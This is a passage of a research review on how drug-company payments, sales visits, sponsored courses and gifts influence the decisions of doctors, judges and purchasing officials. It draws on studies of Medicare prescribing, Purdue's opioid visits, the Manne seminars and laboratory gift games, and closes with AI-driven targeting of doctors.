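A switch between two equally good drugs may cost money without hurting anyone. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, looked for something worse. They picked four situations in which a company's drug was either a poor choice medically or no better than a cheaper one:

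- Denosumab, a bone-strengthening drug, for men with advanced prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment. Guidelines advise against it for these patients.
- Drugs that stimulate the production of white blood cells, for patients whose chemotherapy carries little risk of the fever that these drugs prevent. Guidelines advise against this too.
- Nab-paclitaxel, an expensive form of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, for breast or lung cancer, where it has no added benefit.
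- A branded cancer drug when a generic or near-identical version was available.

For each Medicare patient who developed cancer between 2014 and 2019, Mitchell and colleagues checked whether the patient's oncologist had received a payment for the drug in the previous year. The payments were mostly small, with medians between $60 and $156. Mitchell and colleagues compared patients whose oncologists had received a payment with similar patients whose oncologists had not. They also compared patients whom the same oncologist treated with and without having recently received a payment.

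| Drug | Patients | Difference between paid and unpaid oncologists (percentage points) | Difference within the same oncologist (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | 9,799 | +17.5 | +7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| White blood cell stimulants | 271,485 | +5.8 | +0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Nab-paclitaxel | 86,394 | +7.6 | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| Branded drugs | 13,386 | −4.6 | +1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

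In the stricter comparison, the gap shrinks by more than half for denosumab, by over three-quarters for nab-paclitaxel, and almost to zero for white blood cell stimulants. Oncologists who accept payments evidently differ from those who don't in ways that affect treatment, whether or not they were paid recently.

The remaining difference for denosumab, 7.4 percentage points, is still substantial, given that 31% of patients received the drug when their oncologists had not been paid. If payments caused all of it, they led to unnecessary denosumab for about 220 of the 2,962 patients whose oncologists had been paid. The estimate comes from a minority of oncologists, because more than half had only one patient in the denosumab group and so could not be compared with themselves. An oncologist who becomes interested in a drug might also start prescribing it and accept a company dinner invitation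 in the same month, which would make the dinner look more effective than it was. The study did not track patients' health outcomes.

### Purdue's visits and patients' injuries

Staiger and colleagues also looked at injuries. Massachusetts's 2018 lawsuit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, made public the records of more than 150,000 sales visits in the state between 2007 and 2017. Staiger and colleagues linked these records to the claims of a random fifth of patients in traditional Medicare.

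Purdue sought out heavy prescribers, so visited doctors' prescribing was already following a different trend from that of unvisited doctors before the first visit. Staiger and colleagues therefore compared visited doctors with one another, grouping them by how many visits they received in the year that began with the first one. The 842 "low exposure" doctors had one visit, and the 1,234 "high exposure" doctors had between 2 and 37. The researchers compared the two groups' prescribing over the year and a half after that first year, using the year and a half before the first visit as the baseline. They used another 5,362 doctors whom Purdue never visited only to show the general trend in opioid prescribing.

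High exposure raised prescriptions for the kinds of opioid Purdue sold by 0.77 per doctor per quarter, or 11%. Since the data cover a fifth of traditional Medicare patients, this suggests nearly four extra prescriptions a quarter across all of a doctor's patients in that program. Prescriptions for unrelated medicines, such as statins and diabetes drugs, did not rise similarly, which makes it less likely that these doctors were just getting busier.

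The effect stopped growing after three or four visits. Compared with doctors who had a single visit, those with two increased their prescribing by 5%, which could be chance. The increase was 14.5% after three or four visits, 10% after five to seven and 14% after eight or more. Doctors first visited in 2012 or later responded at least as much as those first visited earlier, even though the public had become more aware of the harm from opioids by then.

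Opioids can make older people unsteady, so Staiger and colleagues also counted hospital and emergency visits for falls and fractures. The number of patients with such an injury rose by 22% across all high-exposure doctors. The increase was largest, at 33%, among patients of doctors with five to seven visits, the only exposure group in which it was statistically significant. An increase of 0.035 patients per doctor per quarter is small, but it amounts to about 43 more injured patients a quarter across all 1,234 doctors in the sample. Overdoses and infections related to drug injection did not rise detectably.

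This study comes closer than the others to following promotion through to the third party, but the link between the extra opioids and the extra injuries is weak in places. Doctors with eight or more visits prescribed clearly more, yet their patients had no significant increase in falls. Doctors with five to seven visits had the clearest increase in falls, but the change in their prescribing was too imprecise to rule out chance. Staiger and colleagues suggest that the most-visited doctors had patients with clearer reasons to take opioids, while doctors in the middle group prescribed them to patients for whom the decision was close. That is plausible, but each group had only about 308 doctors, so the difference between them may also be due to chance.

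A second analysis followed individual patients who were already seeing a doctor before Purdue's first visit. Patients of high-exposure doctors became 4% more likely to fill a prescription for one of these opioids, a change that was not statistically significant, and their falls and fractures did not measurably increase. The extra injuries may have happened to new patients, or to people who saw the visited doctor only occasionally. Falls did rise in some subgroups, by 55% among younger Medicare patients, most of whom qualify through disability, and by over 70% among patients whose main doctor was a specialist. Opioid use also rose more in these two groups than in older patients or patients of primary care doctors, which supports the idea that the drugs caused the additional falls.

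There are two further reasons for caution. Representatives may have returned more often to doctors whose prescribing was already rising, so Staiger and colleagues describe their result as the effect of the whole cycle of visits and responses, not of one more visit. They also found that the prescribing result became statistically indistinguishable from zero when they let trends in the later period depart from parallel by only a quarter of the largest departure in the first year.

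The other problem is that the Medicare data before 2014 do not identify who wrote a prescription, so Staiger and colleagues assigned each patient's prescriptions to every doctor the patient had seen that quarter. For visited doctors, these assignments agreed only 38% of the time with later data that name the prescriber. Results from the later data alone pointed in the same direction, but with just 144 visited doctors they were too imprecise to be conclusive.

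### What reviews of the wider literature add

*Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 19 studies from high-income countries. Fifteen consistently linked contact with companies to more inappropriate prescribing, lower-quality prescribing or higher costs. The other four had mixed results. Combining six of the studies gave an odds ratio of 2.52. At that ratio, if 20% of doctors without company contact prescribed a drug, about 39% of doctors with contact would prescribe it.

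That is far larger than the effects from Mizik and Jacobson or from Datta and Dave, and the difference in methods probably explains much of the gap. Thirteen of the 19 studies compared doctors at a single point in time, so their estimates include differences between doctors that fixed effects would remove. Brax and colleagues also excluded econometric studies, although they included Mizik and Jacobson's. They rated the evidence as moderate in quality. None of the 19 studies measured effects on patients' health.

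Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach (2017), in *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, reviewed 49 studies and concluded that contact with drug companies and gifts from them affect prescribing and probably contribute to irrational use of the companies' drugs. This review also excluded econometric studies, and much of its evidence comes from surveys of doctors' opinions. Such surveys are a poor guide to how much doctors change their prescribing, but they do show how doctors see themselves. In one survey of 105 trainee doctors, 61% believed that gifts and contact with representatives did not influence their own prescribing, while only 16% believed the same of other physicians.

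*Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (Bhadraj and Mangalasserri, 2026) is the most recent of these reviews. It covers 23 sources published between 2014 and 2025, including opinion surveys, policy documents and a study of how long consultations last, so it is more useful for locating gaps than for estimating effects. Bhadraj and Mangalasserri identify a lack of studies that link what representatives say to pharmacy claims. The analysis of 59,814 statin sales calls described earlier did connect the content of calls to prescriptions, but such data are rare. They also note that nobody yet understands how AI-driven electronic detailing changes a doctor's sense of owing something in return.

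### The case that promotion spreads useful drugs

Companies argue that representatives bring busy doctors news they would otherwise miss. The studies of Seroquel and Crestor in the previous section support this, since doctors seemed to act on new findings only after a visit and took in at least part of a warning. Fickweiler and colleagues list a study of 72,114 physicians by Chressanthis and colleagues, in which restrictions on sales visits affected how doctors learned both good and bad news about drugs. This suggests that representatives deliver some of the bad news too.

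Agha and Zeltzer found that payments to doctors increased anticoagulant prescriptions to patients for whom guidelines recommend the drugs, which probably prevented some strokes. The payments also increased prescriptions to patients with a medical reason not to take them. This kind of promotion seems to raise prescribing in general without doing much to direct the drug to the right patients.

Grennan and colleagues argue that payments to doctors can partly correct the underuse of high-priced drugs. A drug under patent may sell for far more than it costs to make, and some patients who would benefit go without it. If a payment leads doctors to prescribe more, more of these patients may get the drug. In the *No Free Lunch?* model, payments move prescribing closer to the ideal level.

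A made-up example shows why patients may still lose. A pill costs $10 to make, sells for $100 and is worth $60 to a certain patient. A doctor who considers price does not prescribe it, but a $15 lunch changes her mind. Society as a whole gains $35, which is the pill's $60 value minus the $10 to make it and the $15 lunch. But the patient and the insurer together pay $100 for something worth $60 and lose $40, while the company gains $75. The patient and insurer would gain only if the pill were worth more than $100 and the doctor had underestimated its value.

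Staiger and colleagues summarize the published model as showing that marketing can help patients when doctors underprescribe a drug, but more generally makes patients worse off. The 2018 version concluded that payments reduce the combined welfare of everyone involved unless they come with enough useful information or with medical benefits that doctors' choices do not already reflect.

It is hard to judge whether promoting opioids did patients more harm than good. Doctors had long been reluctant to prescribe them, and some patients in pain may have been better off after Purdue's sales visits to their doctors. Staiger and colleagues found harm from falls, including broken hips, but could not measure pain relief because Medicare claims do not record pain.

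### From sales representatives to AI persuaders

Every effect described so far comes from a message combined with personal contact and often with lunch, free samples or a fee. Mizik and Jacobson come closest to separating these influences, because they held the number of samples constant and still found that visits had an effect. They had no data on meals or on how well the doctor and the representative knew each other, so the effect could come from information, friendship or both. If Marquardt and Ryan are right that influence unrelated to a drug's quality explains most of the response to visits, an AI system that sends only text might influence doctors much less than a representative does.

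The lower cost of AI-written messages could make up for a weaker effect. Suppose a message has a tenth of the effect of a visit for Mizik and Jacobson's Drug B, or 0.032 new prescriptions. A message every week for a year would then add about 1.7 prescriptions per doctor, five times as many as a single visit. This assumes the fiftieth message works as well as the first, which is unlikely. Purdue's doctors responded about as much to three or four visits as to eight or more, and emails are easier to ignore than a person in the office.

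Some of these findings probably apply to promotion by AI as well. A doctor who is unsure whether to prescribe a drug needs little persuasion, and the patients affected are likely to be those for whom the choice was close. Colleagues who copy a persuaded doctor will do so whether a representative or a chatbot persuaded her. Doctors who believe that drug company lunches influence other doctors but not themselves may well believe the same about AI.

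The influence of AI promotion would also be hard to measure, and could be even harder to measure than that of sales visits. Fixed effects work when the timing of a visit has little to do with existing trends in a doctor's prescribing. If an AI system predicted which doctors were about to prescribe more and contacted them first, its messages would look effective even if nobody read them. The sponsor could measure the messages' actual effect by withholding them from a random group of doctors and comparing that group with the rest. Researchers with only prescription records and the public register of payments could not run this comparison, because an email sent without a meal or other payment doesn't appear in the register.

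## Evidence on judges and purchasing officials

Researchers know much less about influence on judges and purchasing officials than about drug promotion to doctors. The most informative study of judges, *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), measured how their decisions changed after they attended an economics course. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran the course with money from corporations and pro-business foundations, and taught almost half of US federal judges between 1976 and 1998.

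### An economics course for judges

The two-week course covered subjects such as supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. The organizers paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. Both conservative and liberal economists lectured, although George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the liberals got topics on which they were "hardly dangerous". Some donors were interested in antitrust law, which restrains monopolies. Henry Manne, who ran the program, said that he stressed it in letters asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each. Ten paid within a few weeks and the last soon after.

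Ash and colleagues compared attendees only with one another, because judges who never attended already differed from them. The program accepted judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for a later session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on luck. The researchers used fixed effects, as in the studies of doctors, and compared each judge's change after the course with that of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so these colleagues faced similar cases.

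The data covered about 200,000 appeals decisions and a million criminal sentences. After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies, whose rules were often criticized by the economists behind such courses. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The data included too few cases to show a clear effect on antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to donors.

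The course did not emphasize criminal law, and its donors had no obvious interest in longer sentences. Ash and colleagues point to the economic theory of deterrence, in which severe punishment makes up for a low chance of getting caught. If judges applied that idea in sentencing, a program that businesses funded for their own reasons sent more people to prison as a side effect.

It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the ideas and how much from the hotel, the new friendships and the follow-up mailings. Prison became 8 percentage points more likely for crimes unrelated to drugs, but only 4 points more likely for drug crimes, and that smaller increase could be chance. Gratitude for a pleasant fortnight would not explain the difference, but the lectures might, because one of the lecturers, Milton Friedman, favored legalizing drugs.

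The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a small sample of appeals that experts had labeled liberal or conservative, conservative votes on economic cases rose by 5 percentage points in the most cautious estimate and by 30 points in the first six years after judges attended the course. About 46% of such votes were already conservative before the course, so it could change only the other 54%. A 5-point rise means the course changed about 9% of those (0.05/0.54), and a 30-point rise would mean 56%. Ash and colleagues use the 9% figure, which is close to one estimate of the share of viewers Fox News persuaded to vote Republican.

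The finding on regulatory agencies has two weaknesses. Judges were already moving against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. That earlier trend disappears in several alternative analyses, but Ash and colleagues do not rule out this explanation. The effect also disappears when the analysis weights courts and years by caseload, although the sentencing result holds. All the estimates cover the first few years after the course, because the comparison group eventually attended too.

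None of this shows that the judges made worse decisions. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal who later joined the Supreme Court, thanked the program for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Ash and colleagues cite a study by Baye and Wright in which parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. This suggests that the training improved some rulings. Whether the votes against agencies were an improvement depends on one's view of the regulations.

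### Sympathy and precedent in experiments

While the course affected judges' general outlook, experiments can test what sways them in a single case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a realistic appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants.

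The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics, so reading the opinions would not have revealed this influence. The judges may have been unaware of the influence, or may have known that they could not give the defendant's characteristics as a reason.

With only about 16 judges per defendant, the true gap could easily be 30 points larger or smaller. A later experiment, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The results may differ because a war crimes defendant arouses stronger feelings than a party to a traffic dispute. The 45-point gap is therefore not a reliable guide to courtrooms in general. Larger experiments with real judges are feasible, since researchers in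 Pakistan have randomly assigned judges access to an AI tool.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) ran the war crimes experiment on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, the reverse of the judges' pattern. They tried various instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the car accident case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time. The human judges did so significantly less often. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 is a current model.

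A judge at risk of being swayed by sympathy might therefore benefit from asking a model whether the precedents support her decision. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, likewise favor using AI to support judges rather than to imitate them. But a model that follows precedent closely needs the right precedents, and these experiments did not test what happens when someone gives it an invented ruling or leaves out an inconvenient one. The medical models described earlier were swayed by claimed authority, so a model that resists sympathy may still be vulnerable to other kinds of pressure.

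### Buying for a client after a small gift

The clearest evidence on purchasing comes from a laboratory game. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) had students in Munich play buyers, clients and sellers. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer chose between two sellers' products on behalf of a client. Each product was a lottery that paid the client one of two amounts with equal probability. The buyer earned 20 tokens whatever she chose and was told to choose what was best for the client. The seller she picked earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing.

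Before the buyer chose a product, one seller received an extra token. He could keep it or give it to the buyer, who would then receive two. He had to decide before he knew how good his product was, so the gift could not signal quality. The players changed partners every round and sellers never learned what a buyer had chosen, so she could not expect to get more gifts by choosing the giver's product. Sellers in a comparison group could not give gifts.

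| Product of the seller who could give, compared with the rival's | Buyers who chose it when no gifts were possible | When he gave the gift | When he kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 2 tokens more on average | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| Worth the same | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| Worth 2 tokens less | Under 10% | 47% | Almost none |
| Worth 6 tokens less | Under 10% | 49% | Almost none |
| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |

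Giving away one token raised a seller's chance of a sale from 21% to 68%, an increase worth about 7.5 tokens to him (0.47 × 16). About half of the buyers chose the giver's product even when it was worth 6 tokens less and no sensible client could have preferred it. The gift cost those clients at least 2.3 tokens on average, more than the two tokens the buyer had received.

Malmendier and Schmidt also let some buyers purchase for themselves. Fewer than 5% of these buyers chose a giver's product that was worth 6 tokens less. This directly supports the idea that people are easier to influence when someone else bears the cost, at least when the influence is a gift.

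Nearly all the buyers believed that the seller wanted to influence them, and most admitted that he had succeeded. On average, they estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64.0% of the time; the true figure was 63.9%. They thought other buyers had done worse, at 57.9%. The trainee doctors in the previous section also judged their colleagues more harshly than themselves, but most denied any influence on their own prescribing.

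### Disclosure, larger gifts and profit sharing

Malmendier and Schmidt then told clients who had given a gift and what the buyer had chosen. Buyers knew that clients would be told, but still chose the giver 65% of the time, compared with 68% without disclosure. The final study was larger, with 740 students, according to *You owe me*, a summary by Romagnoli (2017) for the American Economic Association. In the final study's online appendix, Malmendier and Schmidt report that a gift raised the giver's chance of a sale by 29 percentage points without disclosure, 22 with disclosure, and 21 with both disclosure and possible punishment. These differences could be due to chance.

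Disclosure may still prevent the worst purchases. When the giver's product was worth 6 tokens less, a gift raised its share by only 7 points with disclosure, compared with 27 without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017), the journal version, concludes that disclosure and limits on gift size "may be ineffective", which is a fair reading.

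Tripling the gift made it less effective. In the 2012 version, buyers chose the giver 50% of the time after a gift of six tokens, compared with 68% after two. Sellers passed the large gift on to buyers in 92% of cases, so buyers may have come to expect it and felt less grateful. A large gift also makes the giver's motive more obvious. But a larger gift worked better in a field experiment by Falk, cited by Malmendier and Schmidt, in which a charity enclosed gifts with its requests for money. A small gift increased the frequency of donations by 17% and a large one by 75%.

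Another remedy was to give the buyer a stake in the outcome. Clients could offer her an amount equal to 10% of their earnings and pay only half of it themselves. When they did, gifts no longer helped sellers whose products were worth 6 tokens less. But only about a quarter of clients made the offer, and buyers seemed to punish those who did not. Without an offer from the client, buyers who had received a gift chose the product worth 6 tokens less in 67% of cases, compared with 49% in the original game.

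The game differs from public purchasing in ways that probably matter. The buyers were students who could not refuse a gift and had no career or professional reputation at stake. Bribery experiments by Abbink and colleagues, which Malmendier and Schmidt cite, found that the risk of a penalty and regular staff rotation significantly reduced corruption. However, the players in Malmendier and Schmidt's game were strangers who never spoke to each other, while a real supplier can build a relationship over years.

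The game also contained no sales messages, so it tests the effect of the inducement without any argument. An AI system could make gifts more effective by working out which officials tend to return favors, but the experiment does not show whether a well-written email creates a sense of obligation. Free help from a sponsor's AI tool might create one, because the time it saves has some value to the official.

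### How little is known about real public buyers

None of the studies above observed a supplier trying to win over a real purchasing official. The closest field evidence is about informing other public officials rather than selling to them. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Azgad-Tromer and Talley in which utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory after taking a finance course. They also cite an experiment by Hjort and colleagues in which mayors in Brazil changed policies after learning research results. Officials evidently respond to what people tell them, but neither study measured how much a vendor could gain by choosing what to tell them.

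Before-and-after comparisons also work less well for purchasing than for prescribing, because an official may award only a dozen contracts a year, each for something different. A generous supplier that wins a contract may also have made the best bid, and checking this requires data on the quality of the losing bids. Until someone collects such data, estimates for public buyers will have to rely on studies of students in Munich and doctors in Massachusetts.

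### How the three professions compare

The professions also differ in how well they would suit an AI persuader. The table gives typical arrangements, which vary between countries and institutions.

| | Doctors | Judges | Purchasing officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an opponent reply? | Only if a rival company also visits | Yes, in a contested case | Rivals submit bids but may not see each other's arguments |
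| Can a sponsor make contact outside the record? | Yes, routinely | Not about a pending case | Often before bidding opens, much less during it |
| How soon does a sponsor see the result? | Within weeks, from prescription records | After months or years, when the court rules | After months, when the official awards the contract |
| Who reviews the decision? | Usually nobody, though an insurer may refuse to pay | A higher court, if someone appeals | Auditors, and losing bidders who complain |

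Doctors look the most exposed on all four features and judges the best protected, but judges' protections apply mainly to individual cases. A sponsor that cannot write to a judge about its own lawsuit may still be able to pay for a course on the relevant area of law. At the Manne seminars, opposing lawyers had no right to reply, and no court record included what the lecturers said.

AI assistants may open another gap, because if a judge privately asks a chatbot about a point of law, neither side sees the answer or can correct it. Human law clerks already have some influence of this kind. Ash and colleagues cite research by Bonica and colleagues showing that the ideology of US Supreme Court clerks sometimes shifts their justice's votes. Unlike a clerk, who works for one justice, a single chatbot may advise hundreds of judges.

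Appellate review is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because parties appeal relatively few decisions of US federal trial courts and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of appeals court decisions. Appeals judges sit in panels of three, so persuading one is not enough to win a case, but a successful argument can spread to other cases through citations. Judges who had taken the Manne course wrote the lead opinion in 28,720 appeals between 1976 and 2005, and later appeals decisions cited those opinions more than 300,000 times.

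The sooner an AI system sees results, the faster it could learn what works. Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether a new message raises its success rate from 10% to 15%. A standard test needs roughly 1,400 decisions, half with each message. A drug company that contacts 1,400 doctors could have its answer within a month or two. A supplier that bids for 50 contracts a year would need 28 years.

A sponsor might try to get around this by testing its messages on substitutes, such as law students or an AI model playing the judge, but this could backfire with judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools on the war crimes case. The students followed the law rather than their sympathies, and GPT-4o later did the same. A lawyer who had rehearsed the appeal on the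 students or GPT-4o would have refined the argument about precedent and neglected the defendant's story, which is what moved the judges.

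## How companies choose which professional to approach and what to say

Drug companies classified doctors by how best to sway them long before they used AI to do it. *Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007) describes the practice from the inside. Adriane Fugh-Berman is a physician who studies drug marketing, and Shahram Ahari is a former sales representative for the drug company Eli Lilly.

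### How representatives adapt to each doctor

Representatives learn to assess a doctor's personality as well as her prescribing. They look around her office for a tennis racquet or a Russian novel, ask about the family photo on her desk, and usually type what they learn into a database afterward. Ahari's approach depended on the type of doctor:

| Type of doctor | Ahari's approach |
|---|---|
| Friendly | Present samples and lunches as gestures of friendship, and later ask for prescriptions as a favor |
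| Skeptical | Bring journal articles that counter her doubts about the drug, and ask her to explain them |
| Prefers a rival's drug | Find out why, then offer more attention or suggest a narrow group of patients for his own drug |
| Agrees with everything | Treat each nod as a commitment, and check the prescription records to see if she kept it |
| Openly trades favors | Mention the next dinner and the next five patients in the same conversation |
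| Refuses visits | Feed the staff and give them the presentation, so that they pass it on |

Ahari used real evidence to approach skeptical doctors. He played dumb while the doctor explained the article to him, then asked her to try his drug in situations where her own explanation supported using it. He also recruited doctors to lecture to their colleagues, and says the main target was the speaker, who might prescribe more of his drug out of gratitude.

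This is one man's experience at one company, and neither author was neutral. Ahari was a paid expert witness for New Hampshire when the state defended a ban on the commercial sale of prescription data. American Medical News' *Drug rep creates stir with details on tricks of his trade* (2007) reports that the article was part of a project to steer doctors away from companies' drug information, and that the project received $400,000 from a legal settlement over the marketing of the drug Neurontin.

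However, other sources support the main points. In *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, another former representative, Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, describes "personality profiles" of doctors and training in how to pitch to each type. The trade magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive* recommended grouping doctors by their attitudes, beliefs and values as well as their prescriptions. It is therefore fairly certain that companies tailored their approach. It is unclear how much this added to sales, because none of these accounts compares a tailored pitch with a standard one.

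### How companies know what each doctor prescribes

Ahari could check a doctor's promises because his company bought prescriber-level data, meaning records of which drugs each named doctor prescribes. Fugh-Berman and Ahari explain how these records reached him:

1. Pharmacies sold their prescription records to data companies. The largest, IMS Health, obtained about 70% of the prescriptions filled in US community pharmacies.
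2. The records left out patients' names and often identified the doctor only by a number, such as a state license number.
3. The data companies matched these numbers to names under license from the American Medical Association, whose Masterfile lists every US physician, including non-members. The association earned more than $44 million from database products in 2005, although it is unclear how much of this came from Masterfile licenses.
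4. Drug companies bought the matched records. Representatives could then see how many prescriptions a doctor wrote for their drug and its competitors, and how her habits changed over time.

Companies used the records to score doctors from one to ten. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, each of the ten groups contains the same amount of business, so the higher groups contain fewer doctors, who each prescribe more. If doctors write a million prescriptions for a class of drugs, each group accounts for 100,000. The top group might be 200 doctors who write 500 each, and the bottom group 4,000 doctors who write 25 each. A company that can afford 200 visits would start with the top group.

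This score measures how much a doctor prescribes, but not how likely marketing is to change that. Some marketers tried to correct for this gap. Fugh-Berman and Ahari quote an industry article that called some low prescribers "hidden gems" because effective marketing could change their habits.

In July 2006, the American Medical Association began letting doctors withhold most of their prescribing data from drug representatives and the representatives' direct supervisors. Higher-level managers could still see all the data, and representatives could still see categories such as "early adopter", which may be all they need to choose an approach. The industry supported this program as a milder alternative to bans like New Hampshire's. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar Vermont law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

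These details are nearly twenty years old, but the business continues. IMS Health is now part of IQVIA, which sells data and software to drug companies. In *Introducing IQVIA Field Force Agent*, Pahare (2025) says the company's reference database covers over 25 million health professionals in 118 countries, and that its AI assistant gives representatives a clear understanding of doctors' prescribing behavior.

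### Targeting individuals when rivals do the same

Companies with good data on doctors can still plan their visits badly. Chicago Booth's *Marketing Prescription Drugs* describes a study by Manchanda, Rossi and Chintagunta, which found that companies sent representatives to doctors who wrote many prescriptions, whether or not those doctors responded to the visits. At least half of the doctors got the wrong number of visits. This suggests that a company could gain by planning visits for each doctor instead of treating everyone in a segment, such as high-volume cardiologists, alike.

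Dong, Manchanda and Chintagunta (2009) studied what such individual targeting is worth when rival companies also choose their targets strategically. According to the online notes *Discrete Choice Models and Continuous Heterogeneity*, they combined a model that estimates how each doctor's prescribing responds to visits with one that describes how companies decide how many visits to give each doctor.

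Including the companies' decisions matters because rivals can cancel out one another's gains. For example, two companies might both know that a certain doctor is easy to sway. A visit costs $200. If only one company visits, it takes nine patients from the other, worth $50 each. If both visit, the effects cancel. Each company does better by visiting, whatever the other does. It gains $250 if it visits alone, and if its rival visits too, it loses $200 instead of the $450 it would lose by staying away. Both therefore visit, and each ends up $200 worse off than if neither had. A company that assumed its rival would stay away would have expected to gain $250.

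The companies' choices of which doctors to visit can also improve estimates of how much each doctor responds to visits. A doctor's own prescriptions show this only roughly, because a few extra in one month may be chance. If a company that knows her well keeps visiting, she probably responds. However, this inference works only if companies choose well, and the Chicago Booth account suggests that many did not.

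### Planning visits over two years

In *Dynamic Allocation of Pharmaceutical Detailing and Sampling for Long-Term Profitability*, Montoya, Netzer and Jedidi (2010) computed a schedule of sales visits and free samples for each doctor. They used a drug company's records on 300 doctors for the 24 months after it launched a drug for a condition in postmenopausal women. The average doctor received 2.18 visits and 9.07 samples a month, and wrote 22.5 new prescriptions a month for this type of drug, 1.62 of them for the new one.

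Their model places each doctor in one of three states and estimates her chance of moving between them from one month to the next. The table gives averages across doctors.

| State | Share of prescriptions that go to the new drug | Next month without marketing | With the average number of visits | With the average number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0.4% | 25% move up | 38% move up | 30% move up |
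| Infrequent | 6.2% | 5% move up, 17% drop | 5% move up, 16% drop | 6% move up, 13% drop |
| Frequent | 19.6% | 61% drop | 60% drop | 51% drop |

So visits worked mainly by getting inactive doctors to start prescribing, while samples worked mainly by keeping frequent prescribers from prescribing less. In Marquardt and Ryan's study of eight drugs, by contrast, experienced prescribers responded more to visits. The new drug had no experienced prescribers at first, which may explain part of the difference.

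The company cannot observe a doctor's state, so it infers it from her prescriptions. Suppose the company thinks a doctor has a 28% chance of being inactive, a 51% chance of being infrequent and a 21% chance of being frequent. (These were roughly the shares of doctors in each state after ten months.) She then writes 20 prescriptions, none of them for the new drug. An inactive doctor would do this 92% of the time (0.996²⁰), an infrequent one 28% of the time and a frequent one 1% of the time. The chance that she is inactive therefore rises from 28% to 64%, which strengthens the case for a visit.

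The last step is to choose the visits and samples that maximize expected long-run profit, with later profit counting slightly less. One extra visit eventually produced 0.55 more prescriptions. Montoya and colleagues valued a prescription with its refills at $300 and put the cost of a visit at $80, so the visit brings in $165. But only a quarter of the effect comes in the first two months, so a manager who looked only that far ahead would count about $41 against the $80 cost and cancel the visit.

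Montoya and colleagues compared their plan with the company's actual visits in the last four months of the data. The company visited 85% of the doctors each month, and those it chose were about as responsive as doctors picked at random. Under the plan, it would have visited only 44%, but more often (3.43 visits a month instead of 2.20). This would have cut spending by 20%, raised prescriptions by 61.9% and increased profit by $412 per doctor per month. At the average rates of visits and samples, roughly $90 of that increase comes from lower spending and the rest from about one extra prescription per doctor per month.

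Nobody tested the plan on real doctors, and there are several reasons to expect a smaller gain. The calculation uses the $300 retail price and subtracts only the cost of visits and samples, leaving out the pharmacies' share and the cost of making the drug. The method also favors doctors who seem responsive, some of whom only seem so by chance. Montoya and colleagues estimate that this would inflate the plan's value by about 10% if the company applied the results to doctors outside the sample. They found no sign that the company had steered its visits toward likely prescribers or responsive doctors, but their test was too imprecise to rule out moderate steering toward responsive ones. The plan's frequent visits may also add less than expected, since Staiger and colleagues found that the response to Purdue's visits leveled off after three or four in a year.

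Even if the true gain were a third as large, it would still attract companies. The study also suggests that much of the benefit of better targeting could come from leaving alone the doctors who do not respond. Companies would then interrupt those doctors less and put more pressure on the responsive ones. The data do not show whether the drug suited the women who would have received the extra prescriptions.

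### What current software does

Companies now sell software, known in the industry as "next best action" systems, that turns this kind of analysis into daily instructions. For each doctor, the software compares actions such as a visit, an email or an invitation to a talk, and recommends the most promising one. Suppose a visit costs $200 and should add 0.8 prescriptions worth $300 each, while an email costs $1 and should add 0.03. The visit is then worth $40 after costs and the email $8. If the doctor saw a representative last week and another visit would add only 0.5 prescriptions, the visit would lose $50 and the system should recommend the email.

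IQVIA and its competitor Veeva describe what a representative sees in their marketing material, but they don't give formulas. Veeva's *A Day in the Life* (2026) advertises an AI agent that uses more than 100 signals to produce a "Hot List" of the five best opportunities, and another that reduces a 20-page document to three talking points. IQVIA (2025) says that its Field Force Agent uses live data to recommend the next action, message and channel. Representatives can ask it questions and get answers as speech, slides or email text.

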